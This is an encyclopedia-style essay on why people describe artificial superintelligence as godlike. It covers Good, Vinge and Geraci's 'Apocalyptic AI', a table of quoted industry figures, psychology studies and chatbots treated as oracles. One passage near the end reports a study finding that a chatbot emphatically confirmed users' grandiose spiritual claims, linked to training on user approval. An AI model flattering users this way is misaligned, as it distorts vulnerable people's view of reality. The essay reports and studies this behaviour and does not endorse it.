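# Artificial superintelligence as a god: religious framings and the debate about physical limits, bottlenecks and adaptation

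## What it means to call superintelligence godlike

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No publicly known system meets this definition. Several companies are trying to build one, and for decades enthusiasts and critics have described the prospect in religious words such as "god", "prophet", "rapture" and "apocalypse". A computer scientist who calls AI "godlike" may mean that it will be very powerful, that it could destroy humanity, or only that he is impressed. A critic who calls the scientist a believer usually means that he would hold his view regardless of the evidence. Much of the disagreement over the comparison comes from confusing these claims.

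### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer goal than ASI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a 2023 essay for the Financial Times, the investor Ian Hogarth says the term usually means a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task humans can. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, defines AGI as AI that understands, learns and applies knowledge in a way that nobody could tell apart from a human's. A system that did all human work by plainly inhuman means would meet Hogarth's definition but not Uyar's. Uyar defines ASI as AI that outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, including wisdom and social skill.

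An intelligence explosion is AI improving AI, with each generation speeding up the development of the next. It would begin once AI could do the work of AI researchers. How fast it could happen is disputed. Uyar cites a simulation by Davidson in which the transition from AGI to ASI takes less than a year.

Rapid transformative AI is the forecast that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but within years rather than generations. A person can accept this forecast and doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, or expect an explosion and doubt the forecast. AI well short of ASI might remake an economy if it were cheap and widely used, while an ASI kept out of factories and hospitals might change little for some time.

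At the end of 2026, AI is very capable but very uneven. In April 2023, Hogarth listed passing the bar exam and writing 40% of a software engineer's code among the achievements of the largest models. The best models now carry out long software tasks with little help and have proved new results in mathematics, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy.

### Where the comparison came from

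The modern argument starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His reasoning is about engineering and needs no theology, but it included a promise of rescue from the start, because the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

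Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea a date and its better-known name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop giving usable answers, and Vinge used the word for a point past which people could no longer forecast. In *Religion among Robots*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2024) traces the word back to Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, though Ulam was recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress in general rather than thinking machines.

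The best-known jibe about the singularity, that it is "the Rapture for nerds", also came from science fiction. Many American evangelical Protestants expect the Rapture, in which God lifts believers up to heaven before the world's last troubles. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) applied the idea to the singularity, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The joke implies that technologists have copied an old story and cast themselves as the people who get saved.

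According to Geraci, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both held that a person's identity is a pattern in the brain, and that a computer running the same pattern would be a duplicate of that person. From this they predicted immortality in machine bodies, the resurrection of the dead by simulation, and the spread of machine minds through the universe. Kurzweil has kept to his forecast. In *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), he told the Associated Press that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI. Asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes, but he went on to describe a sense of purpose. He said his expectations shape how he feels about being alive and what he does with his time. A career in medicine can do the same for a person, so his answer is a smaller admission of religious belief than it sounds.

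Geraci, who teaches at Knox College in Illinois, gave these ideas their academic name, "Apocalyptic AI", in a 2006 article and a 2010 book. The term refers to AI futures in which the present world ends and a transformed one follows. In the 2024 article, he says its adherents believe that progress in computing is inevitable and exponential, that it leads to machines more intelligent than people, and that it will soon let human minds move into robotic bodies. He calls this a "camouflage" of Christianity, a religious promise in secular form, and traces it through American Protestantism to ancient Jewish writing about the end of days. He says he neither supports nor rejects the promise. Separately, he attributes the story's persistence to people who have left the churches but still want what the churches offered.

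The word "apocalyptic" can mislead here. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, told the Associated Press that it was not a negative term in the ancient world. The Greek word means revelation, and apocalypses encouraged people in times of persecution. Geraci's original cases were similarly hopeful. Later talk of human extinction also describes a break in history, but one that ends in disaster, and commentators now call both the hopeful and the disastrous versions apocalyptic.

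The description "Apocalyptic AI" fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely. Good and Hogarth are harder cases, because Good worried about control and didn't include immortality in his argument, and Hogarth's essay contains no uploaded minds or resurrection. If all that remains of Apocalyptic AI is the belief that a machine might end human dominance, its Christian origins explain less of it. In either case, a forecast with religious origins can still be correct.

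### Five senses of "quasi-religious"

Something quasi-religious resembles a religion but isn't necessarily one. With AI, the resemblance can be in the words people use, the attributes they give the machine, the story they tell about it, the way they hold their beliefs, or the groups they form.

Religious vocabulary is the lightest of the five. It is very common, but it is poor evidence of what anyone believes, because critics use it at least as freely as enthusiasts do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said while promoting his own company's models that when people in the industry talk about one true AI, "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, told the Associated Press that some companies were on a "pseudoreligious" quest to build an alternative God. Journalists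 use such language too. The agency's reporter, not Hinton himself, likened the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to a modern-day prophet.

A second sense concerns divine attributes. Western theology has traditionally given God unlimited power (omnipotence), complete knowledge (omniscience) and presence everywhere (omnipresence). Uyar compares these with what an ASI might have. He matches omnipotence with immense computing ability, omniscience with the capacity to gather and combine vast amounts of data, and omnipresence with the reach of the internet, which about 66% of the world's people could use in January 2024. The ASI's attributes are all large but finite. Uyar acknowledges this, writing that unlimited power is a trait ASI "cannot possess" and that it could create virtual worlds but not matter. He still worries that people will treat it as infallible.

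The two columns differ in logic as well as size. ASI is defined by comparison with human beings, while omniscience is absolute, so a mind could be a billion times cleverer than any person and still fall infinitely short of knowing everything. But not every god is all-knowing or all-powerful. Zeus had rivals, lost arguments and could be fooled, and Uyar compares ASI with "the gods of ancient myth", to whom people turned for help and guidance. Calling ASI godlike in the sense that Zeus was a god is a claim about degree, which might be true, whereas no finite machine could be omnipotent.

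The third sense is a story of doom or salvation. The present order will end soon, often within the listener's lifetime, and either paradise or ruin will follow. A few people can still affect how it ends. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tells a sober version of the salvation story, in which AI defeats most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years, if all goes well. Tegmark thinks the heads of the leading companies tell both versions at once. In the Associated Press' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025), he compares the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets with four versions of one Gospel, in which the technology is so dangerous that the speaker has to build it and nobody else may.

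People who use "religion" as an insult usually have the fourth sense in mind, a belief that the believer would keep even if the evidence turned against it. Plenty of religious people would reasonably reject this as an account of their own faith. Weak evidence for a belief doesn't show that it is held this way. Tegmark says the scientific case for merging with machines is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. If Tegmark is right, Kurzweil is overconfident, but Kurzweil might still change his mind if computing stalled for twenty years.

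The last point of comparison is social form, meaning communities with prophets, rituals or heresies. Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* gives Roko's Basilisk as an example. A user of the internet forum LessWrong imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who had heard of it and failed to help bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of the idea and said it had psychologically damaged some readers. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls this AI hell, which is a fair description of the story. He also ranks it above any AI church in size and influence. That is doubtful, because the ban is evidence that the idea frightened somebody but not that many people believed it.

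None of the first three senses implies the fourth. Religious vocabulary doesn't prove dogma, since physicists talked for years about the "God particle" and would have given it up if the collider in Geneva had found nothing. Godlike attributes don't prove it either, because an engineer may credit a future machine with enormous power on the basis of a calculation, and withdraw the claim when somebody finds a mistake. A story of doom and salvation can also be scientific. An astronomer who computes that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2060 is telling people that the world as they know it will end, with salvation for those who act in time, but her forecast is scientific because a better measurement of the orbit would change it. Nor does the fourth sense imply the others, since people have stubbornly believed that house prices never fall without using any religious language.

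Communities differ slightly because they can reward loyalty and punish doubt, which makes stubborn belief more likely. Even then, the evidence of stubborn belief has to come from how members respond when things go against them. Football supporters, for example, have songs and colours and call some people traitors, but most of them can still accept that their team is doing badly.

### The senses in use

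Eight cases, most of them often quoted, show the extent to which one sense of "godlike" can apply without the others. "Not shown" means that the words or acts in a case don't settle whether a sense applies.

| Case | Vocabulary | Divine attributes | Doom or salvation | Belief regardless of evidence | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, "God-like AI" (2023) | Yes | Yes, chiefly power | Yes, chiefly doom | No sign of it | No |
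| Sam Altman, "magic intelligence in the sky" (2023) | Loosely | Presence, at most | No | Not shown | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton, "godlike" (2025) | Yes | Yes, unspecified | Yes, in his warnings | Not shown | No |
| "Feel the AGI" chants at OpenAI (2022) | Loosely | No | An arrival, implied | Not shown | Yes |
| Anthony Levandowski's church (2017 onwards) | Yes | Yes, chiefly knowledge | Guidance | Not shown | Yes |
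| Elon Musk on worship of AI (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Foreseen in others |
| Avital Balwit on "building God" (2026) | Yes, as a joke | Denied | No | No | A shared joke |
| Jensen Huang, "God AI" (2026) | Yes | Yes, knowledge | Rejected | No | No |

Hogarth wrote in April 2023 that a three-letter acronym could not capture the enormity of AGI, so he would call it God-like AI. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and wanted governments to slow the race down. He defines God-like AI as a computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. This definition doesn't require unlimited abilities. Within two sentences, though, he moves from AGI to something "superintelligent", and he admits later in the essay that much of the debate depends on whether AGI would be God-like or merely at human level. In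 the closing pages, which a reader reposted, he warns of an AI "capable of infinite self-improvement". The word "infinite" goes beyond his definition and relies on the metaphor rather than on evidence, though finite improvement would be enough for his argument.

Hogarth is nonetheless a poor example of blind belief, since he says that such AI does not exist yet and that nobody can predict when it will. He reserves the language of faith for the other side, the "evangelists" who promise cures for cancer. He understands them, because his sister, a doctor, died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a treatment. The essay also quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who disagrees with Hogarth about the danger but uses the word "God" too. She tells engineers not to attempt to build one, and her institute had dismissed dangerous God-like AI as "hype".

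Hinton's remark is harder to interpret because the Associated Press quotes only four words, "It really is godlike". He won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. The quotation follows a sentence about rising stakes and investment, and the article includes neither the question nor the rest of his answer. He may have meant power or knowledge, or he may have been expressing awe. The article also reports his warnings of a threat to human existence, which he gives to get the public to press politicians into acting. In the agency's companion list of quotations, he speaks directly about religion and expects AI to harm it, because once people make beings that think for themselves, they may stop believing that God made humans in his image.

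Altman, who runs OpenAI, used his phrase in a Financial Times interview about funding, published as *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'* (2023). He said that November that he hoped to raise much more money from Microsoft, and that ChatGPT and the tools for developers were only channels into OpenAI's single product, "magic intelligence in the sky". He was most likely describing cloud computing in grand terms, since customers draw the intelligence from a distant data centre. The phrase sounds much more mystical when it is quoted without that context, among remarks about God and the Antichrist. Altman also said that OpenAI's models could not do what Newton did when he invented calculus, and that producing new knowledge was the biggest missing piece. AI has since produced a good deal of new mathematics, but his readiness to name the gap suggests that he was not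 professing a faith.

The chants at OpenAI resemble religion in their social form. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, November 2023) that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party. He later commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one whose goals depart from what its makers want, and set it on fire at a gathering of the company's leaders. Employees told the reporters that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. The chanting and burning were rituals by any ordinary standard. But sales teams chant too, and the effigy stood for the possibility that the whole project might go wrong, which looks more like doubt than faith, although religions also burn effigies of devils. These events show what the group did together, but not how its members weighed evidence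 in their work.

Only one of the eight cases is a religion in the legal sense. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, registered a church called Way of the Future with the American tax authorities. Its stated purpose, which Epstein quotes, was the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski gave this god limited attributes at first. He told Wired in 2017 that it would not make lightning or cause hurricanes, but would be a billion times smarter than the smartest human, and asked what else one would call such a thing. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its last $172,000 or so to a civil-rights legal fund. When he relaunched it in November 2023, he went further and spoke of things that can see everything, be everywhere and know everything, and perhaps guide people. By his own account, the church then had a "couple thousand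 people" as members. A church that its founder closed and reopened within three years is weak evidence about Silicon Valley as a whole.

Musk's recent remarks run partly in the opposite direction. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported on 1 December that he had suggested people may eventually worship AI, in a preview of the Tablet Studios podcast *God Coded*. This is a forecast about other people's behaviour, which he can make without worshipping AI himself. In the line that gave the report its title, he puts humans in the divine role, saying that Tesla is building its Optimus robot in the human image, so to Optimus "we are the gods". He doesn't describe AI as the creator either. Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees "Good Chance" Humans Were Created* (2026) records him, in the same podcast, allowing that God may well have made humans in his own image and using the name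 God for whatever created the universe.

Avital Balwit is chief of staff to Amodei, who has himself warned against religious language about AI. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, a May 2026 essay for The Free Press, she describes "building God" as a running joke at Bay Area parties and says that no one she has met means it literally. Her sample is her friends and colleagues, and Levandowski shows that it does not cover everybody. Still, her essay is direct testimony about how the phrase is used by the people outsiders most often suspect of meaning it. A critic who quotes the joke as a confession therefore has to explain why the speakers were not joking.

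She also disagrees with critics who say that AI fills a God-shaped hole in the lives of clever atheists. She thinks working on AI makes people confront old questions about what humans are and what comes after them, which then leads some of them to look for religion. She attends churches and synagogues and prays, though she has not yet had an answer she can recognise. Whether or not her account is true of others, she treats the God she prays to and AI as separate things.

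Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, uses the term "God AI" for something he considers remote. "I guess someday we will have God AI", he said on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, and he put that day on a biblical or even galactic scale. He said God AI would understand human language, genomes, molecules, proteins, amino acids and physics "supremely well". PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* reports that he did not think any company believed it was anywhere near, and that he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to create it. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in calming fears about AI, since he complained in the same conversation that talk of doom scares off investment.

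That definition describes a scientist of extraordinary range, with no power over anyone and no presence anywhere in particular. It falls short of a theologian's idea of God and of what Hogarth feared, because a system could meet it and only answer questions. Huang's objection to the other kind of God AI was political. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* quotes him calling the idea of one monolithic, gigantic company or nation-state "super unhelpful" and too extreme. Huang's claim that God AI is far off and Hogarth's that it may arrive before anyone is ready do not straightforwardly contradict each other, because Huang is talking about mastery of six subjects at once and Hogarth about a machine that can transform the world without supervision.

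## Why people see AI as godlike

Most of the people quoted so far know a good deal about AI, and several have money or a reputation at stake, so their reasons for using religious words may differ from other people's. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to explain why an ordinary person might see a computer program as godlike. One idea is that people understand a strange new thing through something they already know, and gods are a familiar kind of mind without a human body. Another is that people feel awe when a machine does something that seemed to require a person. They may also want a definite answer from an authority free of human weaknesses. The evidence for these ideas is uneven, and researchers gathered much of it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 or soon after.

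### Gods as a model for machines

People usually make sense of machines by comparing them to humans, which is why they thank chatbots and get angry at printers. Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, suggested that people also compare them to gods. People imagine both gods and AI as having powers beyond human ability, and they hope for help from those powers while fearing them. Few people had much direct contact with AI at the time, so they took their ideas about it from films and television.

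Earlier research makes the comparison plausible. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a survey in which Gray and colleagues asked people what mental abilities 13 entities had, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, agency (the ability to make plans and carry them out) and experience (the ability to have sensations and emotions). Later studies found that people credit AI with more agency than experience. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which people credited Google with a level of agency that only Christians' idea of God matched.

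Spatola and Urbanska tested the idea on 76 psychology students at a French university, 63 of them women, with an average age of 19. The students answered the same questions about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals, taken from a scale that psychologists had built to measure attitudes to God. Six questions were positive, such as whether the student could trust the entity to protect them, and four were negative, such as whether they could see it as bad. A clustering method grouped the attitudes that tended to rise and fall together. Attitudes to AI and robots were closely linked, and attitudes to gods were closer to that pair than attitudes to humans or animals were.

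Attitudes to machines and attitudes to gods were linked more strongly on the negative questions (a slope of 0.61) than on the positive ones (0.17). Students who felt angry with gods or disappointed in them tended to feel the same about machines, but trust in one was only weakly related to trust in the other. The method measures which answers go together across students, not whether students think gods and machines are alike. A student who dislikes both the Church and technology companies adds to the correlation without thinking of robots as divine. The students who were keenest on new technology were also more negative about AI, robots and gods, so a third factor may explain part of the link.

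In a separate experiment, Spatola and Urbanska measured reaction times rather than asking for opinions. They had 49 people decide whether strings of letters were real French words. Some words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and others were neutral, such as "silhouette". Before each string, a prime (a word or phrase meant to call up an idea) appeared for 250 milliseconds, with a row of hash signs before and after to make it harder to see. When two ideas are linked in memory, seeing the first normally speeds up recognition of the second.

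After primes about gods, people recognised religious words in 603 milliseconds on average and neutral words in 662, a difference of 59 milliseconds. The difference was also 59 milliseconds after primes about AI and robots, but only 8 after primes about humans and animals and 2 after an irrelevant prime.

These timings are harder to dismiss than the ratings because people can't easily fake a difference of a twentieth of a second. But 49 people is a small sample, and it is odd that machines brought religion to mind exactly as well as gods did. Most people can also read a word in a quarter of a second, so the association may be conscious. An association also isn't necessarily a belief. "Doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse", even though people know they are different jobs. Years of films about robots and the end of the world could have produced the effect by themselves.

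Another explanation, raised in the paper itself, is that people may sort things into those that are like themselves and those that aren't, and so group gods with robots only because neither is human. The experiments didn't include ghosts, aliens or large corporations, any of which people might have put in the same group.

All the students in the study rated their own knowledge of AI near the bottom of the scale. Spatola and Urbanska expected the overlap to disappear among experts, who don't need to borrow from religion to understand a machine. If the researchers are right, Geoffrey Hinton's use of the word "godlike" must have some other source, since few people alive know more about neural networks.

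*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study from the chatbot era, suggests that people rarely compare AI to a god unprompted. Between May 2023 and August 2024, it asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. About 1% likened AI to a god, compared with 10% for a tool. The metaphors became 34% more human-like over that period by the study's measure, so contact with chatbots may be leading people to see AI as more like a person and less like a god. The god metaphor was also among the strongest predictors of trusting AI and wanting to use it, which differs from what was found among the French students, whose feelings about gods and machines overlapped mainly in anger and disappointment.

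### Outside the laws of nature

Gods in many traditions can also work miracles, breaking rules that bind everyone else. Jackson and colleagues tested whether people think of AI in a similar way. The experiment is part of a larger argument that automation weakens religion, partly by giving people another way to achieve practical goals they might once have prayed for, such as curing an illness.

Their fifth study had 1,371 participants. Half read three short paragraphs about advances in AI, and half read three about advances in science. The two sets were loosely matched on language, medicine and agriculture. The AI paragraphs covered ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and internet-connected devices. The science paragraphs covered a brain region involved in producing sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. Participants then rated, from one to seven, how far each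 item was an example of discovering or applying laws of nature.

Readers of the AI paragraphs gave ratings 1.56 points lower, a large difference on a seven-point scale. They found the advances about as impressive as the other group did, so the gap doesn't come from AI seeming more impressive. They also scored 0.71 points lower on questions about whether the reading had strengthened their religious conviction or brought them closer to God.

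Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that being associated with laws of nature is not the same as being constrained by them. They chose the milder question because asking outright whether AI was like God might have influenced people's answers about religion. But the result could simply reflect the fact that photosynthesis is a natural process and ChatGPT is a product. A dishwasher would probably also score low on "discovering laws of nature", even though nobody thinks dishwashers are supernatural. Comparing AI with other engineering, such as bridges or jet engines, would have been a better test.

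The finding about religious conviction has a similar problem. A believer might well feel closer to God after reading how plants turn sunlight into food. Without a third group that read about neither subject, the AI group's lower score could mean that reading about AI weakened people's conviction or that reading about photosynthesis strengthened it.

A supplementary study in the same paper, which used stronger language, found that 76 business executives were more inclined to believe that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature and gives them "superhuman" abilities after a day-long seminar on AI. Executives on a training course are hardly typical, and people talk loosely about breaking the laws of nature when they mean that something surprised them. The executives also credited the new powers to humans using AI, which is closer to Elon Musk's remark that to Tesla's robots "we are the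 gods" than to the worship of a machine.

### Finding AI magical

People tend to feel awe when something is too large or too strange for their picture of the world. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, argue that AI produces awe when it does things that seemed to require distinctly human qualities, such as humour or feeling. For example, someone who knows nothing about how a program predicts which jokes people will find funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour and be astonished, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in old data will be less amazed.

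The researchers therefore predicted that people who know less about AI would be more willing to use it. When they asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers to target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI. Across seven studies, however, people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more willing to use AI or to have it do a task in place of a person.

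Two of the studies directly measured how magical people find AI. In a sample of 1,006 people representative of the United States, those who did worse on a 25-question test agreed more strongly that AI "seems magical", "seems supernatural" and "seems to conjure answers out of thin air". They were also more willing to let AI invent a recipe or a funny story. In the other study, of 1,000 people, those who knew less again found AI more magical and felt more awe, but they rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song, writing a news article or flying a plane, and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity.

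The effects in that study were small. By the published coefficients, someone who scored one standard deviation lower on the knowledge test (a little over two questions out of 17) rated AI about 0.3 points more magical on a seven-point scale and about 0.16 points less capable. Their willingness to adopt AI was less than a tenth of a point higher.

The word "godlike" combines two ideas, that AI is magical and that it is all-powerful. People who find AI magical can't see how it does what it does, but they don't necessarily think it can do everything, just as an audience can be baffled by a card trick without thinking the magician could cure cancer. An engineer may understand in detail how a model learns, find nothing magical in it, and still expect its successors to transform the world, as Ian Hogarth does. So ignorance may explain some of the public's awe, but it doesn't explain well why people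 who build or fund AI expect so much from it.

The last of the seven studies supports this explanation of why AI seems magical. Tully and colleagues gave 1,006 people one of two lists of tasks from the same fields. One list had tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other had tasks that didn't, such as checking facts and sources for a news story. People who knew less about AI were again keener to hand over the first kind of task, but people who knew more were keener to hand over the second. AI is less marvellous when the task doesn't seem to need human qualities, and knowing what it can do then makes people more willing to use it.

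Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI but did not change it, so their results don't show that teaching people about AI would make them less willing to use it. Some other difference between the groups could explain the results. The cross-country comparison also used opinions from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and the student study asked undergraduates about using an early version of ChatGPT for their essays. Chatbots have since become much better, which could make them seem more magical, but also much more ordinary, which could make them seem less so.

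*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzes the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool over six months. It reproduces the overall result, then separates writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. For those last four kinds, each additional standard deviation of AI knowledge was associated with about one-third lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants, the main analysis found no clear relationship (p = .387), although one appeared with the original paper's statistical controls.

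The effect was weakest for the writing assistant, which does not quite fit the magic explanation, because a program that writes fluent prose should seem more magical than one that organises an inbox. Familiarity may be the reason, since about two-thirds of the sample had already used a writing assistant and most had never used the other tools. Inouzhe Valdes did not test whether people found any of the tools magical, so the question is open.

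### Chatbots as oracles

Awe alone doesn't make people obey; they also have to want guidance. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who have written about "godbots" (chatbots that people consult on religious and moral questions), argue that people are drawn to them because they want certainty from an authority beyond human limits. A chatbot can seem like such an authority because it replies at once, in confident prose, and most users have no idea how it arrived at its answers. A priest or a doctor, by contrast, may hesitate or have an obvious personal stake in the matter.

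Several religious chatbots already exist. *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza et al., 2026) lists QuranGPT, Gita GPT, Robo Rabbi and a Catechism Bot, along with an AI Jesus in a Swiss church and a talking statue of the sea goddess Mazu at a temple in Malaysia. Most of these borrow the authority of an existing religion. Someone who uses Gita GPT may revere the Bhagavad Gita and regard the software as just a search engine.

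People who want an answer can also trust a source without evidence that it is reliable. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people read predictions about their own behaviour that supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test. They found the AI predictions highly believable, although all the predictions were fictitious and their trust did not rest on anything the AI had done. Those who believed the AI predictions more also tended to believe the astrological ones and to hold paranormal beliefs. This suggests that some people treat AI, like horoscopes, as a source of personal revelation, though some participants may simply have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

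Cheres and colleagues go further and describe a new form of belief, "GPTheology", in which people treat ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles. Their table of parallels matches prompts with prayers, careful prompt-writing with ritual, and the hidden workings of the model with the mysteries of faith. Some of these parallels are strained. Asking a superior source for help does not by itself make a prompt like a prayer, because people do the same when they consult any expert. A prompt also usually gets a reply within seconds, and the user can often check whether it is right, which is not how most believers would describe prayer.

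Their evidence comes from Reddit, a site of public discussion forums, and it is weak. They searched six forums, including ones devoted to the singularity, transhumanism and Christianity, for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI", "Church of AI" and "pray to AI". This gave them 2,051 posts and comments. Because they searched for religious phrases, the collection cannot show how common such talk is, even on Reddit. Other search phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice", were not religious.

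They then had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text. It produced 7,857 of them, nearly four per text. A model prompted to find religious points will tend to find them, and the paper doesn't report checking the output against human readings. The claim that the religious framing "arose organically" from the discussions is therefore hard to accept.

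Many of the posts were also jokes. One user stayed polite to chatbots in the hope of being spared in the AI revolution. Another was "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death", which Cheres and colleagues say may be ironic. Some posts were more serious, including accounts of people who had used AI to simulate conversations with dead relatives and found it a blessing, but these accounts don't imply that the people thought the AI was divine.

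Records of what people type to a chatbot are better evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employed two of the paper's four authors. In some of these conversations, users treated the AI as an authority over them. Some called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me". In one group of conversations, users treated it as a divine authority.

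The behaviour that Cheres and colleagues describe exists but appears to be rare. Even the most common severe problem that Sharma and colleagues measured, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, that could still affect many people. Other users submitted to the AI in ways that had little to do with religion, calling it "daddy" or "owner".

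In some conversations the religious roles were reversed, and the chatbot emphatically confirmed users' grandiose claims about their own spiritual identity. This reflects flattery more than awe at a superior mind. Companies have often trained chatbots on users' approval, and in the feedback that Sharma and colleagues examined, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm.

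## Whether belief in rapid AI progress works like a religion

Some people found companies, change careers or give away fortunes because they expect AI to outdo human beings within a few years. Awe at a chatbot doesn't explain this, and scholars and critics have looked for the explanation in Christianity, in a family of overlapping movements and in the way investors pay for promises. Their accounts explain much of how the belief spreads, but are much less useful for judging whether it is true or whether believers would give it up if AI stopped improving.

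### An old story with new money

Robert Geraci based his explanation on a comparison of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books on robotics and AI. In the apocalypses, he wrote in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), believers feel out of place in the present world, long for a heavenly new one and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in the robotics and AI books. He told the Associated Press that the newer storytellers "slide out God" and put some law of the cosmos in his place.

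The purified body is the most telling element of the religious pattern, because someone can forecast technical progress, such as AI taking over office work by 2030, without hoping for a new body. The pattern therefore fits many present-day forecasters much worse than it fits Kurzweil and Moravec.

He has since added money as a cause. In TribLive's version of the agency's story, he said that twenty years ago the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money", but that there is now a financial incentive to repeat it. Money explains the timing better than Christianity does, since Christianity was just as available in 2005. But AI began to earn money because it began to work, and a program that works also persuades people who have never read the Book of Revelation. Because the profit motive and the evidence appeared together, timing alone can't show which of them persuaded people.

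Interviews from before the boom give Geraci some support. The sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people at length who were working on AI, virtual reality and other new technology. In SSRC's *The future of the religious past*, he recalls a programmer who called himself Reason and announced, "I will become a god!" A software designer expected people to bargain with AIs as their ancestors had bargained with spirits. Aupers heard these views two decades before ChatGPT, so the recent money can't have caused them. He concedes that the evidence for a technological religion is "overly anecdotal", and his interviews can't show how common such views are among the many thousands who have joined the industry since.

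### The TESCREAL family

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the believers share a set of ideologies as well as a story. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which hopes to overcome the limits of the body and the lifespan with technology;
- extropianism, a community of the 1990s that took mind uploading and life on other planets seriously;
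- singularitarianism, the view that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about;
- cosmism, in which humans merge with their machines and spread through space;
- rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that grew up around the forum LessWrong;
- effective altruism, which applies the same style of reasoning to charity;
- longtermism, which makes the far future a moral priority.

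Torres calls this whole set of beliefs a "secular religion". In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, they list its promises as immortality, a paradise without suffering and even resurrection, for those who have their bodies frozen soon enough. Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later left that too. As a former member, Torres knows things about the movement that outsiders don't, but may overestimate how many others joined it as a substitute for church.

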